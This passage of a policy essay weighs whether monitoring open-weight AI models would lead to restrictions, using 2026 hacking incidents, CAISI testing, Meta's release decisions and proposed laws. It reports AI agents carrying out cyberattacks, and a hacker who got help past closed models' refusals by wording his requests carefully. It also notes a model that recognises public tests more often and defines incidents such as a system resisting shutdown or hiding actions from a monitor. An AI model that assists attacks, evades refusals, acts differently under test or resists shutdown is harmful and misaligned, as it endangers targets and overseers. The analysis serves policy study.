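Alexander also thinks an early campaign would fail and use up the AI safety movement's political capital, because supporters of open weights are powerful and sure they are right. He would rather publish his prediction and let others act after the first serious attack. He would be glad to be wrong, because open models let people own their AI instead of renting it from a company.

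### If no small warning comes

The strongest counterargument, which Alexander raises himself, is that bioterrorism is rare and AI progress is fast, so AI might go from doubling an attack's effectiveness to multiplying it by a thousand with no attempt in between.

Going from 2 to about 1,000 takes nine doublings. If attempts come randomly at an average rate of *a* per year, the chance of none in *t* years is e^(−*at*). Suppose, as an invented example, that serious attempts happen once every two years on average and investigators trace half of them to an open-weight model.

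| Time for AI's help to double | Time from 2× to about 1,000× | Chance of no attempt | Chance of no attempt traced to an open model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 36 months | 22% | 47% |
| 2 months | 18 months | 47% | 69% |
| 1 month | 9 months | 69% | 83% |

A warning may also come late. Halfway through the interval, AI already makes attacks about 45 times more effective, so the first attempt might not be small.

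Alexander replies that AI would probably make attacks more frequent as well as deadlier. If there were two attempts a year, the chance of no attempt would fall from 22% to under 1% in the slowest case and from 69% to 22% in the fastest. He also expects hacking to get the government's attention even if no biological attack comes first. His confidence about pathogens therefore depends partly on hacking serving as a warning.

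### When disasters change policy

Political scientists call such shocks focusing events. *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process* describes them as sudden, rare and harmful events that can mobilise people and open a "window of opportunity" for new policy. In the political scientist John Kingdon's theory of these windows, problems, proposed solutions and political moods develop largely separately, and policy changes when somebody brings them together while a window is open. Windows close quickly, so an advocate who starts drafting a policy after the disaster may be too late.

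Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) compares the politics that followed earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. The 1989 Exxon Valdez oil spill off Alaska is the clearest example of a crisis leading the government to act. Birkland credits public outrage over the visible damage with ending a fourteen-year deadlock in Congress over oil spill legislation. The 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident led to less concrete results, because its effects were intangible and the politics of nuclear power were already highly polarised.

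An attack that used an open-weight model could resemble either case. A hospital turning patients away would be as visible as oil on a beach, while stolen data would be harder to see, more like radiation. The politics are already polarised, as the fight over K3 showed, and it is harder to establish which model an attacker used than which tanker spilled its oil.

The Exxon Valdez case also suggests a limit to Alexander's advice to wait. Congress had tried and failed for fourteen years to pass a law, and that work probably made it easier to pass one in 1990. Writing a bill and working out the objections to it takes much less political capital than campaigning for a ban, so even if Alexander is right about the politics, that is no reason to put off the drafting.

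Birkland also found that earthquakes lead to debates about reducing the damage from future ones, while hurricanes mostly lead to debates about relief. According to a summary on MIT OpenCourseWare, he attributed the difference to the broader and more cohesive coalition of people who work on earthquakes.

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

The nearest thing to a focusing event in 2026 involved PHP, a programming language that runs about 70% of websites. *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026) reports that researchers found several bugs in PHP in 2024, but the bugs went unfixed because nobody could exploit them. In 2026 the security company Calif used closed AI to build working attacks. *How the security community found the PHP flaws* (Krazit, 2026) reports that Calif worked through an OpenAI programme that gives open-source projects access to its restricted cybersecurity models.

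Two critical flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, together let an attacker run commands remotely on a vulnerable server. The PHP Foundation, which maintains the language, kept them quiet from August until it could release fixes on 21 October, though word leaked the night before. Attackers may have known earlier, since *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first attempts to 17 October.

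Defenders reacted strongly. *AI helped discover the PHP vulnerability* (Forlini, 2026) reports that government agencies in the Netherlands and Finland took websites offline as a precaution. The FBI, the NSA and Japan's prime minister all urged people to update. The security firm Palo Alto Networks counted 22.6 million potentially vulnerable installations.

The mass break-ins did not follow. By 26 October, decoy servers had recorded more than 50,000 attempts from 70 countries, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. A researcher at the AI company Perplexity documented 35 successful attacks, but on decoys he had deliberately made easy to break into. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research team, linked the flaws to an attack on a European government agency but withdrew the claim two days later because it could not confirm how the attackers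 had got in. If investigators can't tell which flaw an attacker used, they are unlikely to learn which AI model the attacker used.

No prominent call to limit open-weight models seems to have followed. There was little reason for one, since a closed model had helped find the flaws and no one had traced serious damage to an open one. OpenAI could present the episode as a success in which AI found the flaws before attackers did, as Constantin (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell*. By December, Irei (2026) was asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the industry had overreacted.

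PHP is a weak test of Alexander's prediction because the disaster did not happen. Officials in several countries did act within hours, which supports him. But they told people to install updates, a response that was already available, useful and uncontroversial. This was closer to Birkland's hurricanes than to his earthquakes. Good defence also prevents the kind of harm that Alexander expects to change minds, and people may take the next warning less seriously if they remember this one as a false alarm.

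### Attacks traced to open-weight models

The best-documented attack involving an open-weight model caused little harm by itself. In July 2026 Unit 42 described a hacker in Zhuhai, China, who sent instructions by Telegram to an AI agent running on DeepSeek. The agent searched for vulnerable servers, downloaded attack code from the internet and tried it without further help. It first targeted 84 installations of a program called Langflow and gave up when the only vulnerable one it found had the wrong settings. It then researched ten other software families, picked a more promising target, and failed again because the pages it needed required a login.

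The hacker did steal data from three organisations and run commands on 11 servers, but he carried out those attacks by hand. Unit 42 learned all this only because the agent had accidentally exposed his files to the internet, and investigators can't count on such accidents.

The case is also a poor argument for restricting weights. The hacker used DeepSeek through the company's online service, so he would have had the same help even if DeepSeek had never published the weights. OpenAI refused some of his requests and disabled an account it believes was his, and DeepSeek could have done the same. A critic of open weights can answer that if DeepSeek had cut him off, he could have switched to a downloaded copy.

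Bloomberg's *China’s Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* (2026) reports that hacking groups affiliated with the Chinese state had more than doubled their attacks since they began handing work to AI. That comparison doesn't show how much of the increase AI caused. An American restriction would have done little to prevent the increase, because the groups were using a Chinese model.

Neither report led the US government to restrict open weights. The framework it finished in early August exempted open models, and its September advisory on Chinese AI was about copying.

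These attacks have little in common with focusing events, which are sudden and rare. Alexander himself remarks that hundreds of people are hacked every day. If open models make attacks somewhat more common each month, there may be no single moment when the public notices. Even a spectacular attack may not lead people to ask about AI. In July, according to Uren, a hacker wiped Romania's land registry and brought the country's property market to a standstill. The hacker got in with valid credentials, and nothing in Uren's account suggests that an AI model was involved.

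### Who gets the blame?

Several of the most prominent AI-run attacks involved closed models. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed what it believed was the first large cyberattack carried out mainly by AI. Fox Business' *Chinese hackers weaponize Anthropic's AI in first autonomous cyberattack targeting global organizations* reports that a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, against about 30 organisations. Lawfare describes a less skilled hacker who got similar help from Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 by wording his requests carefully, and argues that he could now do the same with Qwen 3.6 on his own computer.

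If hackers switch to open-weight models, more of the harm will come from models without usage logs. But most of the known cases could still involve closed models, and officials would respond to those.

The Hugging Face breach shows how fast lawmakers can respond. OpenAI identified its own models as the attackers on 21 July, and two days later Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the House. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut down their models (Stan, 2026, *US bill would let DHS shut down 'rogue' AI models*). It would also let the homeland security secretary order the shutdown of any system judged capable of "catastrophic harm".

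The requirement would amount to a ban on publishing powerful open models, which is what supporters of open models feared from California's SB 1047. A breach by closed models, which an open model helped to investigate, could therefore lead to a ban on open ones. Introducing a bill is far easier than passing one, but the example shows how a response can become broader than the evidence behind it.

A Senate bill could have a similar effect. Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Chris Murphy proposed making the developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking incidents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). Companies that sell access to closed models can reduce their risk of liability by monitoring customers, but the main way to reduce it for an open-weight model would be to not publish the weights.

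Hasty measures can also cause unintended harm. The export directive of June 2026 required a licence before any foreigner, inside or outside the United States, could use Anthropic's two newest models. Khawam explains that Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone, including Americans. The company could reverse that within weeks. After September 11, the damage took longer to appear. Scholars Strategy Network's profile *Thomas A. Birkland* describes his finding that the new focus on homeland security drew attention away from natural disasters and weakened the government's ability to manage them, as Hurricane Katrina revealed in 2005.

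### Too late for the model that caused it

A restriction passed after an attack can only stop later releases, so the longer it takes, the less it prevents. The Exxon Valdez ran aground in March 1989, and the resulting law took effect about seventeen months later, in August 1990, even with fourteen years of groundwork. Open models trail closed ones by four to seven months in cybersecurity. If that gap holds, a law that took seventeen months would arrive after open models had overtaken every closed model that existed on the day of the attack. An executive order could be much faster, but the next president could cancel it.

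For hacking, such a delay may be tolerable, because keeping the next, stronger model out of criminals' hands would still do some good. For pathogens, an old model's help stays useful for longer, so a ban after the first attack would leave other attackers with the same help.

Alexander's argument refutes the claim that monitor-and-respond policies will never lead to a restriction, if "never" means under any circumstances. Congress would very probably act after a deadly attack that investigators had firmly traced to an open-weight model. But a government that acts only then is no longer following NTIA's plan, which was to use closed models as an early warning and act before a dangerous open model was released. The government's response would depend on which attack happened to be visible, whom investigators could blame and which bill was ready at the time.

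His argument also depends on an attack that is both small enough to survive and shocking enough to change policy. Many cyberattacks are survivable, but they are so common that the public may not treat any of them as a turning point. A biological attack would shock the public, but it is the type of attack least certain to be preceded by a small warning.

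## What does monitoring achieve if no restriction follows?

A deadly attack might force a government to restrict open-weight models, but until then a monitor-and-respond policy produces only test results. Its defenders argue that these results are still useful because they help people prepare for dangers and deter developers from publishing dangerous models. The results can help people prepare even if everyone knows the government won't act, but they deter only developers who think it might.

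### How much time a warning buys

Suppose defenders need *t* months to prepare for a new kind of attack, open models gain the necessary ability *m* months after closed ones, and officials take *d* months to test the closed model and publish the result. Defenders who start preparing only when the open model appears are exposed for *t* months. Those who start when they read the official result are exposed for

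max(0, *d* + *t* − *m*)

If defenders need six months to prepare, the open model lags by five months and testing takes one month (all invented figures), the warning cuts their exposure from six months to two. If testing took five months, the warning would arrive with the open model and would not help. While defenders are short of time, publishing the warning a month sooner helps them as much as an extra month of lag would.

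CyScenarioBench, a set of long simulated cyberattacks, is an example of this kind of warning. According to Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, every publicly evaluated model scored 0% on it at the end of 2025. Closed models began to solve some of its tasks in early 2026, and the open-weight Kimi K3 had done so by the summer. Anyone who followed the test had a few months' notice that open models might soon manage such attacks.

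Those results came from a security company, and AI companies often announce their own models' abilities, so official testing is not the only source of warnings. Official testing adds most when a developer publishes little. Kitson (2026), in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, notes that Meta presented its closed Muse Wonder as a frontier model without releasing any performance data. In such cases, a government tester could tell defenders which abilities to prepare for.

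A warning also has to reach people who can use it. According to TechInformed, British and American testers concluded that K3 could autonomously attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" if somebody directed it and gave it initial network access. The finding identifies who should worry, but these companies are also among the least likely to read a government assessment or have staff who can respond to it. They would probably benefit only if their software suppliers acted for them.

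Attackers can read the assessments too. When officials name the open model most capable of hacking, attackers don't have to compare models themselves. The harm is probably small, because private testers publish similar rankings.

### What governments did with the results

CAISI, the American testing body, built up a record of Chinese models over several months. It found that Kimi K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model when it was released in November 2025. In April 2026 it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, which became the most capable Chinese model it had assessed, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that model's overall abilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, which was six months older. K3 then beat GLM-5.2 at hacking.

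A legislator could use this record to show how quickly the best downloadable models were changing, without relying on figures from companies that sell AI. The record could also help Congress write a narrower law. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) opposes restrictions based on speculative risks but supports more government monitoring, partly because an early "heads up" makes overbroad reactions less likely.

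However, officials have mostly used the results to judge whether the United States is ahead. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick responded to the K3 assessment by posting that the model remained behind America's leading ones. An official worried about misuse needs to know whether a model has passed a fixed level of danger, and a model can pass that level while still trailing American ones. Officials could use the same test scores for both purposes if the testers kept using the same tests and somebody had set the level.

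There is little public evidence that the assessments changed a decision. Moonshot published K3 on schedule, and the administration's threats against the company were about copying. The K3 result may have weakened the case for sanctions by showing how far K3 trailed the best closed models. That would be a proper use of monitoring, since a reassuring result should make a restriction less likely. But accounts of the administration's retreat emphasise lobbying and Xi Jinping's planned visit, so the assessment's influence is unclear.

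Official tests have had no obvious role in purchasing decisions either. Congress barred the Pentagon from using DeepSeek and AI from certain adversary countries. Because the ban depends on who made a model, test scores don't change which models it covers. A Just Security article proposes testing standards that would apply to every model, whatever its origin. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, the agency that houses CAISI, can already issue such guidelines. It can't make them binding, but buyers could choose to insist on them.

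One problem with keeping a consistent record is that the tests outsiders can check most easily may be the ones that models recognise most often. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, from April 2026, says that the company's Muse Spark model remarked that somebody might be testing it in 19.8% of samples from publicly available tests, against 2.0% from Meta's internal ones. Meta found limited evidence that this changed the model's behaviour, and none in tests of dangerous abilities. A testing agency could keep some tests secret, but legislators would then have to take its word for the results.

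### When would a developer hold back?

A developer that cares only about its own gains and losses will hold back a model if

*q* × *L* > *G*

where *G* is what it gains from publishing, *L* is what it loses if the government responds and *q* is the chance that the government does. With an invented gain of 10 and a loss of 100, the chance has to exceed 10%.

With the invented odds used earlier, the chance of restriction is 4.8% and the expected loss is 4.8, so the developer publishes. If the legal power were certain and leaders were 60% likely to use it rather than 40%, the chance would rise to about 14% and the developer would hold back. Perfect detection alone would still leave the chance below 10%. So if the critics are right that the government is unlikely to act, better monitoring will rarely deter anyone by itself.

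The calculation also assumes that a government response makes the developer lose much more than the release was worth. Blocking a release leaves the developer roughly where it would have been if it had held the model back voluntarily, so it loses little by trying to release it. A loss of 100 has to come from something else, such as a fine, sanctions or lost government contracts.

A threat to restrict future releases can even lead developers to publish sooner. Suppose a company can publish now and gain 10, or spend six months on safety tests first. If there is a 30% chance that a restriction arrives during those six months, the expected gain from waiting is only 7. The careful company bears this risk alone, because companies that have already published keep their gains. A government could avoid this by applying its penalties to models published after it announced the threat.

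Monitoring could also deter a developer without any prospect of a restriction, if bad publicity drove customers away. Suppose an unfavourable official assessment has a 30% chance of costing the developer 20 units of business. That adds 6 to the expected loss of 4.8, for a total of 10.8, which is just enough to make the developer hold back.

The case of K3 suggests the effect can be weak. Official testers found in July that K3's safeguards did not block their attacks, yet Kimi models still led American companies' spending on open models in a September survey. Many of those companies were buying a cheap model for coding, and a lack of safeguards against hacking would not make it worse at coding.

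### Why OpenAI delayed gpt-oss

In July 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, postponed the launch of gpt-oss, the company's first open language model in about five years, a week before it was due. BGR's *OpenAI's Open ChatGPT Model Has Been Delayed Again* quotes him as saying the company needed "time to run additional safety tests". According to The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025), Aidan Clark, a research leader at the company, explained why open weights needed extra care. "This one can't be deprecated," he wrote, meaning that OpenAI could not withdraw the model later. OpenAI released the weights on 5 August, about three weeks after the planned date.

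Fear of a government restriction probably doesn't explain OpenAI's testing. President Trump had revoked Biden's AI order in January, and his AI Action Plan, published while OpenAI was still testing, left the decision to publish weights to developers. If the company had been worried about a restriction in early July, it had less reason to be by the end of the month, and it kept testing.

Clark's explanation fits the facts better. Because the release was irreversible, any serious harm would have damaged the company's reputation long afterwards, and a three-week delay was a small sacrifice to reduce that risk. But after the delay OpenAI went ahead, even though its tests suggested that the release could add new biological capabilities.

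Commercial motives had more influence on which model OpenAI published. AI Frontiers reports that OpenAI approved gpt-oss partly because it was less capable than the best closed models, including OpenAI's own GPT-5, which came out two days later. According to *OpenAI launches its first open model in years* (Goldman, 2025), the company wanted to get off the "wrong side of history" on openness while keeping its most valuable technology private. Releasing a model that trails the frontier achieves both and also adds less danger, so an outsider can't tell from the choice of model whether safety or commerce mattered more to OpenAI.

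### Meta's changing decisions about Muse

Meta was the best-known American publisher of open weights until it became more cautious. In July 2025 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that the company would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source" (Fortune, 2025). When Meta launched Muse Spark in April 2026, it kept the weights private and limited even paid access to selected partners, though it hoped to open later versions (Fortune, 2026). Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, said the model "in its current form is not suitable for open sourcing" (Chavez, 2026, *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*).

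Meta's own safety report supports that judgement. Under its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, Meta checks its models for catastrophic risks in chemistry and biology, cybersecurity and loss of control. It rates a model high risk if releasing it could substantially contribute to one of the threats listed in the framework. Meta could not rule this out for Muse Spark in chemistry and biology, so it rated the model high risk before safeguards.

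Meta rated the model's risk with safeguards as moderate or lower and released it in its Meta AI assistant. The safeguards included training the model to refuse dangerous requests, detecting persistent malicious use and watching for suspicious behaviour over long periods. None of these would work reliably once the weights were published. Meta also did not test the effects of malicious fine-tuning, because it assumed users would not have the weights. The April assessment therefore did not show that an open release would be safe.

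The same report shows how much the answer would have depended on the baseline. Meta compared Muse Spark with three unnamed open models on tests of the hardest steps in making and using chemical and biological weapons.

| Area tested | Muse Spark | Best of the three open models |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical threats | 66.7 | 53.3 |
| Biological threats | 50.0 | 56.3 |
| Carrying out an attack | 92.0 | 92.0 |

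An official applying NTIA's marginal-risk test might have concluded that publishing Muse Spark's weights would add little biological risk, because an open model already scored higher. Meta still kept the weights private, which looks like more restraint than the test would have required.

Meta's restraint lasted about six months. On 10 August, it published Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model distilled from Muse, under a permissive licence (Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026)). The same day, it promised to open the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, a later version of the model it had held back, according to Fortune (2026). It released them on 15 October as Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion parameters, about 27 times as many as Glimmer (PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026)).

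Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) reports that the model received additional safety training because open weights carry their own risks, and that it met the thresholds for release. The announcement does not explain what had made the April model unsuitable or how the new version had overcome the problem. It also does not mention tests of malicious fine-tuning, which would show whether a hostile user could undo the additional training. Meta had also renamed its framework the Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework, but the announcement does not state whether the thresholds had changed. Readers could not tell from it whether the model had become safer or the standard had become easier to meet. An independent tester using the same tests in April and October could have helped to settle this.

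Government monitoring explains little of this sequence. No American agency could have blocked the release, and the White House framework of August 2026 exempted open models from pre-release review.

Meta had more to consider under European law. According to Kitson, the European Commission can require assessments before release and fine a company up to 3% of its global turnover. The EU's AI Act also exempts open-source models from some documentation duties unless they pose a "systemic risk". Constantin (2026) points out in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* that this condition excludes frontier models from the exemption. The exemption may have made Glimmer slightly more attractive to publish, but it is a weaker explanation for Muse Spark Open, which is far larger and has a licence with commercial conditions.

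Legal liability is a plausible reason for keeping the strongest models closed. AI Frontiers lists five American states, including California and New York, that had tried to codify or extend developers' liability when other people misuse or modify their models. A company that cannot control copies of its weights has few ways to reduce that liability. But there is no sign that the law became more lenient between April and October, when Meta changed its mind.

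The gain from publishing, however, was growing. Chavez examined 50 government-backed projects outside the United States and China to build language models. Meta's earlier Llama models were the base in 14 of the 36 cases where a project disclosed building on an existing model, more than any other family. But Alibaba's Qwen, which had appeared in only one project before 2025, gained one each quarter that year. If Meta stopped publishing, governments that had built on Llama might turn to Chinese models for their next version. Fortune reports that Zuckerberg described open models as critical to challenging Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot.

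In the deterrence formula, this raises *G*, the gain from publishing. If *G* doubles from 10 to 20, the chance of a government response must exceed 20% to deter the developer, so a 14% chance is no longer enough. Competition from models that the government did not restrict can therefore weaken its influence over the developers it could restrict.

Commercial motives would also explain which models Meta kept closed. It released Muse Spark 1.3 in early September without saying whether it would open the weights, and published the weights of version 1.2 six weeks later. It has kept the stronger Muse Wonder private, which Wang attributed to security and performance. Meta would make these choices if it wanted customers for its best model and influence through its older ones. It would also make them if it considered only its newest models dangerous, because equivalents of the older ones were already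 public.

Meta has given safety as a reason for both closing and opening its models, so its statements about safety don't settle the question. In 2025 Zuckerberg cited new safety concerns as grounds for caution. In his August 2026 essay *The Future is for Everyone*, he called a "balance of power" the foundation of safety and argued against concentrating AI in a few institutions. The two positions are compatible if Meta thinks only some models are too dangerous to publish, but the company alone decides which ones.

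### How monitoring can delay action or decay

Monitoring can make it easier to postpone a decision. A government that funds a testing programme can point to it when critics demand action, and opponents of restrictions can support testing as the responsible alternative. AI Frontiers proposes a similar approach, which would require evidence with a minimum level of confidence before any restriction while the government builds its capacity to track emerging risks. AI Frontiers would also accept mandatory outside evaluations before release. But the evidence on open models tends to stay ambiguous, so a government could follow this advice for years and still need more evidence before deciding.

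Without a testing programme, the same government might also have done nothing, in which case monitoring delays nothing. Monitoring does harm only if it replaces a measure the government would otherwise have taken. The American record contains no clear case of this, since the officials who opposed restrictions in 2025 did so because they feared regulation would stifle innovation.

Testing programmes can also fall behind without anybody deciding to end them. CAISI has taken between one and about five weeks to publish an assessment of a new open model. Suppose an agency can afford 12 thorough assessments a year, and developers publish 12 models that need one in the first year. If the number of such models grows by half each year and the budget stays the same, the agency will cover 67% of them in the second year and 44% in the third.

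An agency in that position has to test fewer models, test them less thoroughly or publish later. Each choice reduces what defenders learn, but outsiders might find the decline hard to notice because the agency would still be publishing reports. The danger is greatest if the public assumes that an untested model is safe because there has been no warning about it. An agency could easily reduce that danger by publishing a list of the models it has not assessed.

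## Which instruments prepared in advance would make the threat credible?

In the summer of 2026, American officials threatened Moonshot with sanctions, but they had no law, threshold or procedure that could have stopped a dangerous release. Several proposals from that year would put one in place before the next alarming model is released.

### What preparation changes

Drafting takes time that a government doesn't have when a model is about to come out. The sponsors of the AI Kill Switch Act already had a text when the Hugging Face breach gave them an occasion to introduce it, so they seemed to react within days. Their draft is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face published its account of the breach.

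Preparation also moves the political fight to a time when fewer people stand to lose, because nobody depends on a model that doesn't exist yet. If Congress set a threshold above the abilities of every open model now public, companies such as Lindy and Coinbase could keep using the open models they run today. Developers who plan to publish stronger models would still object, as would their investors, but the developers' customers would have less reason to join them.

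A prepared rule also makes inaction visible. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, by a former State Department official, describes how CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release. The results then stayed inside the government for months because the Commerce Department's leaders could not decide what to do, so outsiders had no decision to criticise. If the law had required the department to publish the results within 30 days or explain why not, somebody would have had to sign the explanation.

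### Six designs

The proposals act at different points, from the developer's own computers to the companies that host a finished model.

| Instrument | Who decides | What sets it off | Speed | What it can't reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published threshold with a default hold | Congress or an agency sets it; testers measure | A test score | Same day | Foreign developers |
| Mandatory testing before release | A government or supervised industry tester | A planned release | Weeks | Dangers the tests miss |
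| Market access conditional on tests | The tester, then Commerce | An offer to American customers | Weeks | Private downloads |
| Export controls | Commerce | A letter or a rule | Days, by letter | Misuse at home; published copies |
| Duties on hosts and cloud providers | Commerce | A finding against a company or type of product | Months to prepare, then quick | People who run models themselves |
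| Emergency shutdown | Homeland security secretary | An incident that has happened | Days | Downloaded weights |

A default hold delays publication, without officials having to make a new decision, of any model that reaches a set score on a named test. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) explains that without a common standard, one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. The paper proposes tying the degree of openness to demonstrated safety, but a threshold for dangerous ability is easier to apply because current tests cannot prove safety.

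Mandatory testing would supply the score, and the government already has a voluntary version. The August framework for closed models came out of the executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The director of the NSA decides which models are good enough at hacking to qualify, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026). The government then gets up to 30 days with the model before the developer shares it with other trusted partners. A rejected draft allowed 90 days, and some in the industry had wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

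Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* points out that the order does not authorise any mandatory licence or clearance. Congress could keep the order's tester and 30-day period, but make the review compulsory and include open models. Tech Policy Press wants any mandatory review to include open models, but calls a ban on them a terrible idea.

Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026) would require any model, Chinese or American, to pass assessments for hacking, biological weapons and escape from human control before entering the American market. A model could lose its access if later tests found a flaw. China already requires developers to submit a model to its internet regulator and satisfy its content rules before offering it to the public. The American requirement would constrain companies that sell or host models, but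 a developer that refused the tests could still post its weights on a foreign site. The rule might also have prevented Hugging Face from using GLM-5.2 when the company needed a model that would not refuse to analyse an attack.

Export controls work best while an American company holds the only copy. Khawam describes the June directive to Anthropic, a single letter that took two closed models offline worldwide. A similar letter might stop an American developer from posting weights, since posting them sends them abroad, but after publication there is no exporter left to stop. Another article in Just Security argues that controls on open models would force developers to check who their customers are, which would end open access while doing little about misuse at home.

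The government tried something similar in the 1990s, when it restricted exports of strong encryption as a munition, and the policy collapsed. Seekr's *The Rules Always Arrive Late* (2026), from an AI company that signed the July letter, attributes this to mathematics that was already public, courts that treated source code as protected expression, and software that shipped from other countries. The same three problems could arise with model weights.

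Duties on hosts would apply to the companies through which most businesses access very large models. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues for abandoning export controls, but also says that firms providing access to models are often best placed to act against misuse. Hosts currently do little testing. *Test, Standardize, Restrict* found only one major provider, Microsoft, that had publicly claimed to have tested a specific Chinese model. Microsoft's documentation now leaves customers to evaluate any models that Microsoft doesn't sell directly.

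The article proposes basing restrictions on the Commerce Department's power over foreign technology in American supply chains, which officials considered using against Chinese models in 2025. It cites two precedents. In June 2024 the department prohibited the products of the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky because Russian law could compel the company to help the intelligence services, regardless of how well the software worked. In January 2025 it prohibited a category of technology for internet-connected cars from suppliers under Chinese or Russian jurisdiction. A rule of the second type could use test results to define which models it covers. But the power applies to foreign suppliers, so it would not cover an equally dangerous American model.

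### The AI Kill Switch Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) covers a company that runs an AI system, offers it to others through a hosted service or something similar, and, with its affiliates, earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The computing used to develop the system must also have cost more than $100 million. The bill therefore doesn't cover a company that only publishes weights. The sponsors' announcement, the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), describes the bill more broadly, as applying to developers of the most powerful systems, which would amount to a ban on publishing powerful weights.

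The bill's treatment of a company that publishes weights and also sells a hosted version is less clear, because the bill would require the company to be able to shut the technology down. The homeland security secretary would update the definitions every year and would have to consider how developers make weights available. So whether the bill restricts open models would depend partly on later rules.

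Its emergency power starts after the harm, because the secretary must first find that an incident has occurred. Incidents include a system resisting a lawful shutdown, hiding its actions from a monitor, or behaving in an unintended way that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million of damage. A model that helps a criminal by following instructions fits these definitions less clearly.

Once the secretary makes that finding, the process is fast. A company has 48 hours to ask for reconsideration, and the order stays in force meanwhile. If the secretary does not answer within five days, the request fails, and the company can then go to a federal appeals court. Ignoring an order could lead to a fine of up to $20 million a day. These powers would help with an escaped closed model, but if a criminal runs an open model on his own machine, there is no company for the order to bind.

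### Two weeks before release

Suppose an American developer plans to publish a model's weights on day 15. On day 1, government testers find that the model, without its safeguards, completes AISI's 32-step attack on a simulated company in six of ten attempts. That is about as often as the most reliable closed models and far more often than Kimi K3. Under a hypothetical default hold, a model that succeeds in at least five of ten attempts must wait 30 days before release.

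| Day | Monitoring alone | Default hold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Testers record the result, which has no legal effect. | The developer may not publish before day 31. |
| 8 | Testers finish a report, as quickly as they did for K3, and officials begin to debate it. | A longer retest is ready. If the model falls short, the hold ends and the release goes ahead on day 15. |
| 15 | The developer publishes, unless officials have persuaded it to wait. | Selected software makers are using the model to find and fix flaws. |
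| 31 | Anyone has been able to download the weights for 16 days. | The hold ends, unless a named official extends it and publishes the reasons. |

Persuasion can work, as it did when OpenAI agreed to stage the release of GPT-5.6 at the White House's request. But the developer in the example could refuse without breaking any law, and would have less reason to wait if a rival were planning its own release.

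By itself, the hold guarantees a delay of only 16 days, which is short compared with the lag between closed and open models. But it lets officials extend the delay before anyone has the weights, and it forces them to decide publicly whether to do so.

The earlier chain of invented odds gives an idea of the difference. Under monitoring, five links had to hold and the chance of a restriction was 4.8%. With a default hold, keep detection at 80%. Suppose officials accept the score 90% of the time, because they need to agree only that the model reached it and not that harm will follow. The legal power is certain, leaders leave the hold in place 70% of the time, and the hold begins in time in 90% of cases. The chance becomes

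0.8 × 0.9 × 1 × 0.7 × 0.9 ≈ 0.45

This estimate assumes that the law exists. If Congress has a one-in-five chance of passing and keeping it, and the earlier odds apply if it doesn't, the overall chance is about 13%. Most of the difficulty has moved from the two weeks before a release to the years when Congress could legislate.

A law must also specify what happens if officials have not acted by day 31. If the hold lapses, the model can be released because the agency was distracted, whereas a hold that continues until somebody clears the model can block a harmless one indefinitely for the same reason. The second design is more restrictive, but harder to pass and to defend in court.

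The same model from a Chinese developer would come out on day 15 under either policy.

### Is publishing weights speech?

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects free speech, and courts are especially suspicious of rules that require permission before somebody speaks. Courts have not settled whether model weights count as speech.

*There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (Rozenshtein, 2024) argues that programmers use source code to express ideas to each other, while weights function mainly as instructions for a machine. On that view, the court decisions that protected encryption code would not automatically cover weights. A later Lawfare article replies that language models are models of expressive activity and have a clear claim to be treated as speech themselves. If so, a restriction on weights would face strict scrutiny, which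 requires the government to show a compelling interest and use narrowly tailored means. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* argues that the amendment could make some laws on weights unconstitutional but does not prevent safety laws generally.

*A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) draws the most useful conclusion for a legislator, that any licensing system should include procedural protections whether or not weights turn out to be speech. *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a Supreme Court case on film censorship, suggests what these might be. The Court required the censor to bear the burden of proof, restrain a film only briefly, and get a prompt decision from a judge.

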